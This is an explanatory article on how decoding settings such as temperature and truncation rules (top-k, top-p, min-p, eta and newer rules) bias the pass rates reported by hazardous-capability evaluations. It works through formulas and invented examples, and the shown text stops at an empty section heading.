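# How discarding improbable tokens during sampling biases pass rates in hazardous-capability evaluations

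## What a pass rate measures and how a model's answer is sampled

A hazardous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a corporate network or planning laboratory work on a pathogen. The result is usually a pass rate, which is the share of attempts at a task that a grader marks as successful.

A language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, or token. Separate software called the decoder then picks a token, usually using a random number, so the same question can get different answers. Before picking, many decoders discard the improbable tokens, a step called truncation (not to be confused with cutting an answer short). Truncation changes which answers can appear and how often, so it can change the pass rate even when the model is the same. No published study appears to have varied truncation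 on a hazardous-capability test, so the likely size of the effect there has to be estimated from derivations and evidence on related tasks.

### What the evaluation asks

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question as what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. A novice lacks nearly everything an attack needs, while a state laboratory may lack only one piece of expertise, so a model output that is worthless to one can be decisive for the other. The primer also warns that performance varies considerably with prompts, tools, time and the user's skill.

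In cybersecurity, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on capture-the-flag tasks, in which the tester hides a secret string inside a deliberately vulnerable system and the model has to recover it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of 71 such tasks covering skills like web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering. A run passes if it produces the string and fails otherwise. Each model made five independent runs per task, so its score on the suite summarises 355 runs. AISI also uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in which a run can earn partial credit for the steps it completes.

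Evaluators report results as simple frequencies. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version of the model completed the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, harder network in 3 of 10.

Each of these figures depends on the test conditions as well as the model. For its trend estimates, AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). It acknowledges that results under this cap understate what the models can do, but it uses a fixed cap so that it can compare models over time. The decoder's settings are another such condition, though evaluators discuss them less.

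### From scores to a sampled token

A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given all the text so far, it computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Dividing by T widens the gaps between scores when T is below 1 and narrows them when T is above 1. The ratio of any two tokens' probabilities is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T), so halving the temperature squares that ratio.

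*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary customer-support agent with a vocabulary of four tokens. The scores for its next action are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
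| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

Temperature changes how far apart the tokens' probabilities are, but not their order. The least likely token, denying the request, changes by the largest factor and is about a hundred times as probable at temperature 2 as at temperature 0.5.

Plain sampling draws from one of these rows unmodified. The decoder lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number and picks the token whose segment contains that number. At temperature 1, looking up the order occupies the segment from 0 to 0.637 and escalating the case occupies the segment from 0.637 to 0.839, so a draw of 0.70 escalates the case. Greedy decoding uses no random number and always picks the most probable token, which here is the order lookup. Plain sampling approaches greedy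 decoding as T shrinks towards zero. The formula divides by T, so it is undefined at T = 0, and software that offers a "temperature 0" option generally switches to greedy decoding or something close to it.

With truncation, the decoder deletes some tokens from the row, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, and draws from the tokens that are left. If it deleted only the denial at temperature 1, the probability of the order lookup would rise from 0.637 to about 0.649, and the denial could never occur. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, which keeps only the most probable token. Common truncation rules use different criteria for which tokens to delete.

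### The probability of a whole answer

After each draw the decoder appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of scores. A completion y made of L tokens, written in reply to a prompt x, therefore has the probability

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)

A decoder setting that changes each token's probability only slightly can greatly change the probability of a long answer, because the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 200-token answer has a probability of about 13% if each token has a probability of 0.99, and about 37% if each has a probability of 0.995.

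The chance that one attempt succeeds is the sum of P(y | x) over every completion y that the grader would pass. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows around 10⁹⁴ continuations of only 20 tokens. That is too many to sum over directly, so evaluators sample some attempts and count the successes instead.

Agents complicate the picture a little. An agent is a model inside a loop: it writes some output, software reads the output as an action (running a command, say), the environment returns a result, and the result joins the text that the model sees next. The probability of a whole run is then a product over rounds, and each round contributes two factors:

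P(run) = Πᵣ P(model's output in round r | context so far) × P(environment's response | action, state of the environment)

The decoder's settings directly affect only the model's factor, which is itself a product of token probabilities. They also affect later steps indirectly, because a different command brings back a different response, which the model then continues from. In a sealed test system, the environment's factor may be close to 1, because the same command nearly always gives the same result. With live websites or changing databases it is not close to 1, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed does not stop a webpage from changing. A capture-the-flag run can also be very long. The suite that McFadyen and colleagues describe caps each run at 50 million tokens, including text the model reads as well as text it generates.

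### One attempt and several

Here s is the probability that a single attempt at a given task succeeds at a given decoder setting. It can be anywhere from 0 to 1 under plain sampling, but only 0 or 1 under greedy decoding with no other source of randomness, because every attempt then gives the same answer.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how s changes between these regimes in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*. They tested four openly available models on three ordinary benchmarks (coding, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs), typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. Either s starts at 1 under greedy decoding and falls as the temperature rises, or it starts at 0, climbs to a single peak and then falls. Greedy decoding therefore gives a pass rate of 0 on questions of the second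 kind, even though the model can sometimes answer them correctly.

An actor who can try repeatedly cares less about s than about the chance of succeeding at least once. This is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex models, includes three programming problems that a single sample solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. For ten attempts, the formula gives probabilities of practically 1, 0.84 and 0.05 that at least one succeeds. For a hundred attempts, it gives 0.39 for the hardest problem.

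Pass@10 has to be calculated for each problem separately and then averaged. The average of those three single-attempt probabilities is 0.36, and putting 0.36 into the formula gives a pass@10 of 0.99. The actual average over the three problems is 0.63, because repeated attempts help little on a problem the model almost never solves.

In practice s is unknown. The evaluator has n attempts at a task, of which c succeeded, and an obvious move is to put c/n in place of s. Chen and colleagues show that this is biased, and one can see the direction from the shape of the function. (1 − s)ᵏ curves upwards, so random error in c/n inflates the estimated chance of total failure on average, and the resulting pass@k comes out too low. Their replacement, for n at least as large as k, is

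pass@k estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, taken from the n, that contain no success. Any given group of k independent attempts fails completely with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, so the share has exactly that value on average, and the estimator is unbiased. If fewer than k of the attempts failed, no all-failure group exists and the estimate is 1.

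For example, AISI counted 3 successes in 10 attempts on the harder network. For k = 3, there are 120 groups of three attempts, and 35 of them contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71. The shortcut 1 − 0.7³ gives 0.66. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and reported results for k up to 100.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on evaluating coding agents, says the estimator assumes that each attempt is an independent draw from the model's output distribution and that n is reasonably large relative to k. That distribution depends on the sampling settings. Every sampling result in the Codex paper used top-p at 0.95, a truncation rule that keeps the most likely tokens up to a total of about 95% probability. The estimator is unbiased for pass@k under that truncated distribution, but not necessarily for pass@k under plain sampling.

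### Bias and noise

A reported pass rate can differ from the rate an evaluator wants to know because of noise, bias, or both. Noise is the random variation that comes from which attempts happened to be sampled. Bias is the error that would remain even after averaging the results of many repeated evaluations.

More attempts reduce the noise in a pass rate. For a single task with success probability s, the standard error over n attempts is the square root of s(1 − s)/n. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has a success rate of 24% under plain sampling and 30% under the truncated setting the evaluator uses. Ten attempts give a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is too large to reveal a 6-point gap. A thousand attempts give about 1.4 points, so the evaluator reports 30% with an interval of roughly 27% to 33%, which excludes the plain-sampling rate. The extra attempts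 make the estimate of the truncated rate more precise but don't remove the bias from truncation.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a score averaged over many questions into two parts, one from sampling the answers and one from the choice of questions. Repeated attempts shrink only the sampling part. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, five attempts per question reduce the total variance to 47% of its single-attempt value, and no number of attempts can reduce it below a third. Adding questions reduces the remaining variance, but neither adding questions nor repeating attempts reduces bias.

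Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, unless the lower temperature is what one wants to study. His example uses true/false questions answered in a single token, where the probability of a correct answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly across questions between 1/3 and 1. The average score is 2/3. Under greedy decoding, the model always answers a question correctly if that probability is above one half and always incorrectly if it is below. Three quarters of the range from 1/3 to 1 lies above one half, so the score rises to 3/4. Since greedy decoding is truncation to one token, this is a case of truncation inflating a score, by about 8 points, and adding more questions would not remove the inflation. The inflation depends on how difficulty is spread. If the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, both scores would be one half, because the gains on some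 questions would cancel the losses on others.

### Biased relative to what

Miller's greedy score of 3/4 is an error only for someone who wanted the temperature-1 score. For someone who wanted to know how the model does under greedy decoding it is simply the right answer. The same holds for truncation generally, and the definition has to name what it compares with:

truncation bias = expected pass rate under the truncated setting used − success rate under the reference setting

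The reference setting is the sampling setting whose success rate the evaluator wants to know. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use statistical terms to make a similar point about tests of attacks on AI systems in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They call a measured rate an estimate and the quantity it is supposed to approximate an estimand, and argue that confidence intervals cannot correct a mismatch between the two. For example, comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would be wrong however many patients were studied. They count temperature and decoding scheme as part of a system's configuration.

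At least three sampling settings could plausibly serve as the reference, and the invented task above shows how much the choice matters. One is the model's full distribution at temperature 1. This setting leaves the model's scores unchanged and discards no tokens, and another laboratory with access to the model can reproduce it without knowing anything about a product. Against this reference, the measured 30% is 6 points too high. However, few users may sample that way, and temperature 1 has no special connection with what a model can do. In the measurements by Orly and colleagues, the peak falls at different temperatures for different questions.

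Another candidate for the reference is the configuration users will get, with the temperature and truncation the provider has set. If the provider's product uses the same truncation as the evaluator, the bias on the invented task is zero. This reference is closest to ordinary use, but providers can change their settings, and models that people can download and run themselves have no single configuration.

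The remaining candidate is the best configuration a capable user could choose. If some other setting brought the success rate to 41%, the measured 30% would be 11 points too low, and the evaluation would have understated the hazard. McFadyen and colleagues draw a comparable distinction for computing budgets, where high-budget results bear on what well-resourced actors could achieve and low-budget results bear on misuse by people with less. Which setting is best depends on the target, such as success within a given number of attempts. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Both values come from runs that truncated sampling with top-p fixed at 0.95, and the best temperatures might have been different under plain sampling.

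## Rules for discarding improbable tokens

At each step, the tokens that survive truncation form the kept set K, and their total probability before rescaling is the kept mass m. The decoder then draws token i with probability

qᵢ = pᵢ / m if i is in K, and 0 otherwise

The rules below differ only in how they choose K. Dividing by m raises every surviving token's probability by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change. Researchers developed most of these rules to make generated text read better, and the usual settings reflect that aim rather than an evaluator's aim of measuring how often a model succeeds.

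### Top-k and top-p

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, where k is a fixed number such as 20 or 50. It is simple and prevents the decoder from drawing from the far tail of the distribution, but the number of sensible next tokens changes from step to step. According to *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a fixed k discards many reasonable tokens more or less arbitrarily when the distribution is nearly flat, and keeps unsuitable tokens to reach k when one token has nearly all the probability.

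*Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (Zhou, Keuper and Fritz, 2024) arranges sentences from English Wikipedia into a tree of shared openings to measure how much the number of possible next words varies. Sentences that begin "The first" continue with 8,463 different words, and those that begin "The first two" continue with 888. The paper compares each kept set of tokens with the smallest one that would cover every continuation in the tree. If that ideal set has 100 tokens, keeping 50 gives a recall of 0.5. Keeping 150 gives full recall but a "risk" of 0.5, because the surplus is half the size of the ideal set. A fixed k can't do well on both measures when the ideal size varies this much. The tree leaves out sentences with proper names or other words missing from a general word list, so discarding rare technical names would not lower a rule's recall.

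Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, fixes a total probability instead of a count. The decoder sorts the tokens from most to least probable and keeps them until the running total reaches a target P, usually 0.9 or 0.95:

K = the first j tokens, where j is the smallest number with p₁ + p₂ + … + pⱼ ≥ P

Top-p keeps fewer tokens when the model's probability is concentrated on a few of them and more when it is spread over many. It is also the only rule here that guarantees the kept tokens have a total probability of at least P at every step.

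### Why discard tokens at all

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, use the way language models are trained to explain why discarding improbable tokens improves their output. For each token that occurs in the training text, the model receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it had given that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and 13.8 for a probability of one in a million, and it goes to infinity as p goes to zero. A model that can't determine which tokens are impossible therefore does best by leaving a little probability on every token.

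They write the result as a mixture:

model's distribution = λ × true distribution + (1 − λ) × near-uniform distribution

The true distribution is the one the training text came from, and λ is a number close to 1 that may vary with the context. Statisticians call the near-uniform part smoothing. On this view, truncation is a form of desmoothing that tries to keep the tokens that had some probability under the true distribution and delete those that have probability only because of smoothing.

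Even if a model gives implausible tokens little probability at each step, they can damage a long answer, because the chance of avoiding them all shrinks with each token. One bad draw can also spoil what follows. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate this with an older kind of model, which predicts each word from the previous four using counts. After they smoothed it with a uniform distribution, a single word drawn from outside its counts produced a context that was not in its training data, and the rest of the passage was nonsense.

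Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is an idealisation. To derive their rule, they also assume that smoothing is weaker where the model spreads its probability widely, which they call probably their most tenuous assumption. A rule based only on probabilities also can't separate a token that has a probability of 0.0005 because of smoothing from one that is rare but correct.

From this picture they draw two principles. A decoder shouldn't truncate a token with high probability, and it should truncate only tokens that are also improbable relative to the rest of the distribution. The first principle on its own gives epsilon sampling:

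K = all tokens with pᵢ > ε

where ε is a small constant such as 0.0003 or 0.0009. If no token clears the threshold, the decoder needs a fallback. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, define the common rules in one notation and have the decoder take the most probable token in that case.

Epsilon sampling is too strict when many continuations are reasonable. Probabilities sum to one, so at most 1/ε tokens can exceed ε, which is about 1,100 for ε = 0.0009. After the single word "The", top-p sampling from GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) keeps more than ten thousand. Eta sampling fixes this by lowering the threshold when the distribution is spread out:

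K = all tokens with pᵢ > η, where η = min(ε, a × exp(−H)) and H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. For a uniform distribution over N tokens, exp(−H) equals 1/N. Hewitt and colleagues set a to the square root of ε, so ε = 0.0009 gives a = 0.03. With these values, the second term sets the cutoff only when the entropy is higher than that of a uniform distribution over about 33 tokens, and at lower entropy eta sampling is the same as epsilon sampling.

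Top-p breaks the first principle because it can delete a token whose probability is almost 1 − P, where P is the cumulative probability it aims to keep. For a document beginning "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. Top-p at 0.95 reaches its target with that one word and deletes every other continuation. After "My name", "is" also has a probability of 0.96, so top-p deletes "was". Hewitt and colleagues compared contexts of different entropy and found that top-p cuts low-entropy distributions heavily, while epsilon sampling does the same to high-entropy ones.

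Hewitt and colleagues suspected that this heavy cutting makes text repetitive, because it can leave only the token that continues a repetition. To test this, they took the first 35 words of 101 Wikipedia biographies, repeated the last three tokens five more times, and counted how often GPT-2 large kept repeating them. It did so in 47% of completions under top-p, against 23% under epsilon sampling and 26% under eta sampling. But on a prompt that listed countries with their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital, while the other two rules also allowed continuations that broke the pattern. They accept that top-p may be better for answering questions. Truncation that is too heavy for writing prose might therefore raise a model's score on a test.

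### A cutoff relative to the top token

Another way to adapt is to compare each token with the most probable one. The adaptive plausibility cutoff is

K = all tokens with pᵢ ≥ α × p_max

where p_max is the top token's probability and α is a fraction between 0 and 1. The top token always passes, so this rule needs no fallback. At α = 1 it becomes greedy decoding (unless tokens tie for first place), and at α = 0 it becomes plain sampling.

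The rule began as one component of a different method. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) searched for text to which a large "expert" model assigns a much higher probability than a small "amateur" model does. It scored each token by the difference between the two log-probabilities, on the theory that small models are more prone to faults such as repetition. The score works badly by itself. In one context, the irrelevant token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur. Both are negligible, but their ratio is so large that the token outscored every sensible continuation. The score can also penalize a correct token. After "unic", both models assign a probability of about 0.99 to the token that completes "unicorn", so its score is almost zero and a worse token can score higher.

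Li and colleagues applied the cutoff to the expert's probabilities, which prevents both errors. The cutoff excludes "NetMessage" because it is far less probable than the top token, and it leaves only the correct token after "unic". They used α = 0.1 throughout. When they removed the cutoff, the output's similarity to human text fell from 0.92 to 0.01 on MAUVE, an automatic measure with a maximum of 1.

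Min-p sampling drops the amateur model and the scoring, and samples from the tokens that pass the cutoff. Andrew Baker devised it and shared it with hobbyists who run open models. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) then tested it formally in *Turning Up the Heat*. They acknowledge that it resembles the earlier constraint, but say they differ in using it as a complete sampling method. They used α = 0.05 and 0.1 in their main benchmark experiments and recommend that range for general use. In a study where people rated stories, they used 0.05 and 0.2. They also mention values of 0.5 to 0.7 or higher for very high temperatures, with some loss of diversity. "Min-p" without a stated α could therefore mean quite different amounts of truncation.

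### The same token in two contexts

Two invented distributions over a 50-token vocabulary show how the rules disagree. Each contains one token with a probability of exactly 0.03.

In the spread-out distribution, the ten most likely tokens have probabilities 0.20, 0.18, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, and the other 40 have 0.001 each. In the confident distribution, the four most likely tokens have 0.90, 0.03, 0.016 and 0.008, and the other 46 have 0.001 each. The temperature is 1. For top-k, k is 4, because the usual values of 20 or 50 would keep much or all of the 50-token vocabulary.

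| Rule | Spread-out: tokens kept (kept mass) | 0.03 token | Confident: tokens kept (kept mass) | 0.03 token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 4 | 4 (0.65) | removed | 4 (0.954) | kept |
| Top-p, P = 0.95 | 10 (0.96) | kept | 4 (0.954) | kept |
| Epsilon or eta, ε = 0.0009 | 50 (1.00) | kept | 50 (1.00) | kept |
| Min-p, α = 0.05 | 10 (0.96) | kept | 1 (0.90) | removed |

With min-p, the threshold in the spread-out case is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, so min-p keeps the token, and rescaling raises its probability from 0.03 to 0.031. In the confident case, the threshold is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, so min-p discards the token, whose probability is again 0.03. Top-k considers only rank, so it discards the token in the spread-out case, where it ranks eighth, and keeps it in the confident case, where it ranks second.

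Top-p keeps the token in both cases, but in the confident case this depends on the target P. At P = 0.9, the top token alone would meet the target, and the rule would delete all the others. Epsilon and eta sampling delete nothing here, because even the tail tokens have probabilities above 0.0009. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, most of the tail would fall below that value.

The confident column also shows that the complaint about top-p applies to min-p. Min-p always keeps only the top token when the others together hold less than α × p_max, which happens when p_max is above 1/(1 + α). That is about 0.952 for α = 0.05 and 0.909 for α = 0.1, close to the points where top-p at 0.95 and 0.9 would do the same. After "Donald", the other names share 0.04 and the min-p threshold at α = 0.05 is 0.048, so min-p would also allow only "Trump". Min-p can also keep a single token at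 much lower confidence if the rest of the probability is spread thinly. If the top token has 0.60 and a hundred others have 0.004 each, the threshold at α = 0.05 is 0.03, so min-p discards 40% of the probability in one step, whereas top-p at 0.95 would keep 88 of those hundred tokens.

### Temperature comes first, usually

Min-p implementations apply the temperature before they compute the threshold, as Nguyen and colleagues describe. This changes what α means. Let r be the ratio of a token's probability to the top token's at temperature 1. Dividing the scores by T turns that ratio into r^(1/T), so the token survives if r^(1/T) ≥ α, which is the same as

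r ≥ α^T

For α = 0.05, the cutoff on the original ratio is about 0.17 at T = 0.6 and 0.011 at T = 1.5. A low temperature therefore makes min-p stricter and also favours the likeliest of the tokens it keeps. A high temperature has the opposite effects. In the spread-out distribution above, the 0.03 token has a ratio of 0.15, so min-p keeps it at temperature 1 but removes it at 0.6. In the confident distribution its ratio is 0.033, so min-p removes it at temperature 1 but keeps it at 1.5.

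Nguyen and colleagues give a real example in which a model completes a sentence saying that rainbows come from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At temperature 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. A cutoff of 0.1 would set the threshold at 9.8% and remove "sunlight". At temperature 3, "light" falls to 34.4% and "sunlight" rises to 8.1%. The threshold falls to 3.4%, so "sunlight" stays, and after rescaling the decoder picks it 19.1% of the time. A decoder that truncated before applying the temperature would not produce "sunlight" at any temperature with this cutoff.

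This also affects comparisons between the two papers that used α = 0.1. In contrastive decoding, Li and colleagues varied the temperature only for the amateur model, so their cutoff always removed tokens less than a tenth as probable as the expert model's most probable token. At temperature 3, min-p with the same α removes only tokens less than a thousandth as probable as the model's most probable token, because 0.1³ is 0.001.

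The set of tokens that top-p keeps also depends on the temperature, because a higher temperature flattens the distribution and more tokens are needed to reach a total probability of p. Top-k keeps the same k tokens at any temperature, because temperature doesn't change how the tokens rank by probability. Temperature still changes the kept tokens' relative probabilities and the total probability they hold before the others are discarded.

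Order also matters when a decoder applies several truncation rules in turn. For example, a decoder might apply top-k at 4 and then top-p at 0.8 to the spread-out distribution. If it rescales after top-k, the top three tokens hold 0.53/0.65, or about 82%, of the remaining probability, and top-p deletes the fourth. If top-p uses the original probabilities, all four remain. Min-p gives the same result either way, because rescaling doesn't change the ratios between probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues found that combining truncation methods can hurt performance, and they recommend using min-p as the main method.

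### Newer rules

Several newer rules try to stay useful at high temperatures, where top-p and min-p let in more of the tail. *Top-nσ* (2024) works on the raw scores instead of the probabilities. It keeps every token whose score is within n standard deviations of the highest:

K = all tokens with zᵢ ≥ z_max − n × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores over the whole vocabulary, and n is usually 1. The rule is based on the observation that most tokens' scores form a large, noisy mass, while the highest score is roughly 10 standard deviations above the average. Dividing the scores by T scales zᵢ, z_max and σ by the same factor, so T cancels from the inequality and the rule keeps the same tokens at every temperature.

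Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, object that σ mostly reflects thousands of tokens that have nothing to do with the context. Their rule looks for a cliff near the top of the list. It sorts the scores from highest to lowest and calculates, for each position i,

wᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ₊₁) / (R × i)

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in the vocabulary. A large wᵢ means a steep drop after position i, and dividing by i gives more weight to drops near the top. Min-k cuts the list where wᵢ is largest. In the spread-out distribution this is after the tenth token, where the probability falls from 0.02 to 0.001. Temperature cancels here as well, because it divides both the drops and R by T.

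Min-k also has a fallback for nearly flat scores, which keeps at least τ/R tokens, rounded down, with τ = 3 by default. This minimum reaches two tokens only when R is at most 1.5, which would make the most likely token in the vocabulary less than five times as probable as the least likely. A trained model will hardly ever produce such a distribution, which may be why Ding and colleagues found that results barely depend on τ. The fallback would depend on temperature if it used scaled scores, since R shrinks as T rises, but their algorithm computes it from the raw scores and applies the temperature afterwards. Four people compared 200 pairs of texts and preferred Min-k in 75 cases and top-nσ in 67, calling the rest ties. The difference is not statistically significant.

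The other recent rule, Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, present as having no parameter to tune. It calculates the threshold from the whole distribution after temperature:

K = all tokens with pᵢ ≥ Σⱼ pⱼ²

The sum of squares is the probability that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. Tan and colleagues treat one draw as the decoder's choice and the other as the correct token, so the sum becomes the probability that a sampled token is correct. They keep only tokens that are at least that probable. This interpretation assumes that the model's probabilities match how likely each token is to be correct. The sum can't exceed p_max, so at least one token is always kept.

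The p-less rule has no parameter, but it can still discard much of the probability. Its threshold, the sum of the squared token probabilities, is at least p_max², so it is at least as high as the min-p threshold at 0.05 whenever the top token has a probability of 0.05 or more. In the spread-out distribution, the threshold is 0.131, and only three tokens survive, with a total probability of 0.53.

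Recomputing the two invented distributions at three temperatures gives these numbers of kept tokens:

| Rule | Spread-out, T = 0.6 / 1 / 1.5 | Confident, T = 0.6 / 1 / 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 4 | 4 / 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 / 4 |
| Top-p, P = 0.95 | 7 / 10 / 39 | 1 / 4 / 43 |
| Min-p, α = 0.05 | 7 / 10 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| P-less | 2 / 3 / 5 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 7 / 7 / 7 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Min-k, τ = 3 | 10 / 10 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

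Top-p is the rule most affected by temperature. At temperature 1.5, it keeps 43 of the 50 tokens in the confident case, where the model had put 90% of its probability on one token at temperature 1. The counts for top-nσ and Min-k stay steady, but the two rules keep different tokens in the spread-out case. For example, top-nσ removes the 0.03 token and Min-k keeps it. The counts would differ with a realistic vocabulary, especially for top-nσ, because σ depends on all the improbable tokens.

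### Correct tokens in the tail

All of these rules discard improbable tokens on the assumption that they are likely to be mistakes. Ding and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail when a question depends on very rare knowledge, such as an obscure name, because the model may give the correct token a probability so low that it looks like noise. They caution that aggressive truncation by any method might then remove the correct answer, and suggest that future work combine truncation with looking facts up in an outside source.

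Suppose the first token of such a name has a probability of 0.002 and the top token has 0.60. Plain sampling at temperature 1 would draw the rare token about once in 500 tries. Min-p at 0.05 discards every token with a probability below 0.03 (0.05 × 0.60), so it would never draw the rare token at that step. The model might still get to the name through other wording, but how often is hard to predict from the formulas. Hewitt and colleagues say it is very difficult to work out which kinds of whole sequences a truncation rule excludes, even for their own rules.

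## When truncation raises the success rate and when it lowers it

Truncation can delete either the only token that leads to a correct answer or a token that would have made an otherwise correct answer wrong. Which effect is larger on a given task can be derived from the rescaling formula. The derivation holds for any model, but it depends on quantities that nobody appears to have measured on a hazardous-capability task. Throughout, the comparison is with plain sampling at the same temperature, so the two settings differ only in the deleted tokens.

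### Gains and losses across whole answers

Let mₜ be the kept mass at step t of a completion y, and let W(y) be the product of the kept masses along it:

W(y) = m₁ × m₂ × … × m_L

Truncation divides each surviving token's probability by the kept mass at that step. The probability of the whole completion under truncation is therefore

q(y) = p(y) / W(y) if every token of y survives, and 0 otherwise

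W(y) is never more than 1, so no surviving completion becomes less probable. Adding up q(y) over the completions that the grader would pass, and subtracting the same sum for p(y), splits the truncation bias into two parts:

truncation bias = gain − loss

gain = Σ p(y) × (1/W(y) − 1), over passing completions that survive

loss = Σ p(y), over passing completions that truncation removes

Suppose a model passes a task 20% of the time under plain sampling, and passing completions that survive truncation account for 15 of those 20 percentage points. If W is 0.6 for all the survivors, truncation raises their combined frequency from 15% to 25%. The other 5 points are lost, so the measured success rate is 25%, which is 5 points too high. If W is 0.9 instead, the survivors' frequency rises only to about 16.7%, and the measured rate is about 3 points too low.

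W usually differs between completions, so truncation changes their relative frequencies. A completion with a probability of 0.020 and a W of 0.9 rises to 0.022. Another, with a probability of 0.015, passes through less certain steps and has a W of 0.5, so it rises to 0.030 and overtakes the first. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with a four-letter alphabet, in which top-k reverses which of two strings is more probable.

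They also compared ordinary truncation with a version that deletes the same strings but leaves the remaining ones in their original proportions. This is roughly what an evaluator would get by sampling whole answers without truncation and discarding any that contained a token truncation would have removed. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters and top-p at 0.95, ordinary truncation scored 0.49 on MAUVE, the measure of similarity to human text, and the proportional version scored 0.17. One of their explanations is that in repetitive loops the kept tokens already hold nearly all the probability at each step, so step-by-step rescaling boosts loops less than other text. The experiment concerns prose, not pass rates, but it shows that rescaling has a large effect beyond that of deletion.

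### What one truncated step does

The split into gain and loss is exact, but it requires knowing what truncation does to every passing completion. The direction of the bias is easier to see in a single sampling step.

At some point in an answer, give each possible next token a later success rate, which is the chance that the finished answer passes if the decoder draws that token and then continues with plain sampling. Let A be the average later success rate of the kept tokens and R the average for the removed tokens, both weighted by the tokens' probabilities. With kept mass m, plain sampling succeeds from this point with probability mA + (1 − m)R. A decoder that truncates this step and no other succeeds with probability A. The difference is

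change = (1 − m) × (A − R)

Truncating a step raises the success rate if the kept tokens lead to success more often than the removed ones, and lowers it if they lead to success less often. The change can't exceed the total probability of the removed tokens. For example, suppose the kept tokens hold 95% of the probability (m = 0.95) and lead to success 40% of the time (A = 0.40). If the removed tokens lead to success 10% of the time (R = 0.10), truncation raises the success rate by 1.5 percentage points. If they lead to success 70% of the time (R = 0.70), it lowers the rate by 1.5 points.

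This rule doesn't require improbable tokens to be bad. A language model's probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, which may differ from the text a grader would pass. Hewitt and colleagues give reasons to expect an effect in either direction. They think a word drawn because of smoothing would probably lead to low-quality text about whatever topic it introduced, which would make R low. They also warn that truncation could stop models from talking about names and topics that are already rare, so R could be higher than A on a task that needs one of those names.

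A later success rate can't be calculated exactly for a real model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) considers the same quantity, the chance that an event will eventually occur given the text so far. This chance is the weighted average of the chances after each possible next token, so the calculation branches at every step and quickly becomes unmanageable. An evaluator with access to the model could still estimate A and R at one chosen step by forcing a kept or removed token and sampling continuations. If a removed token leads to success 22% of the time, a hundred continuations from it would give a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

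### Adding up the steps

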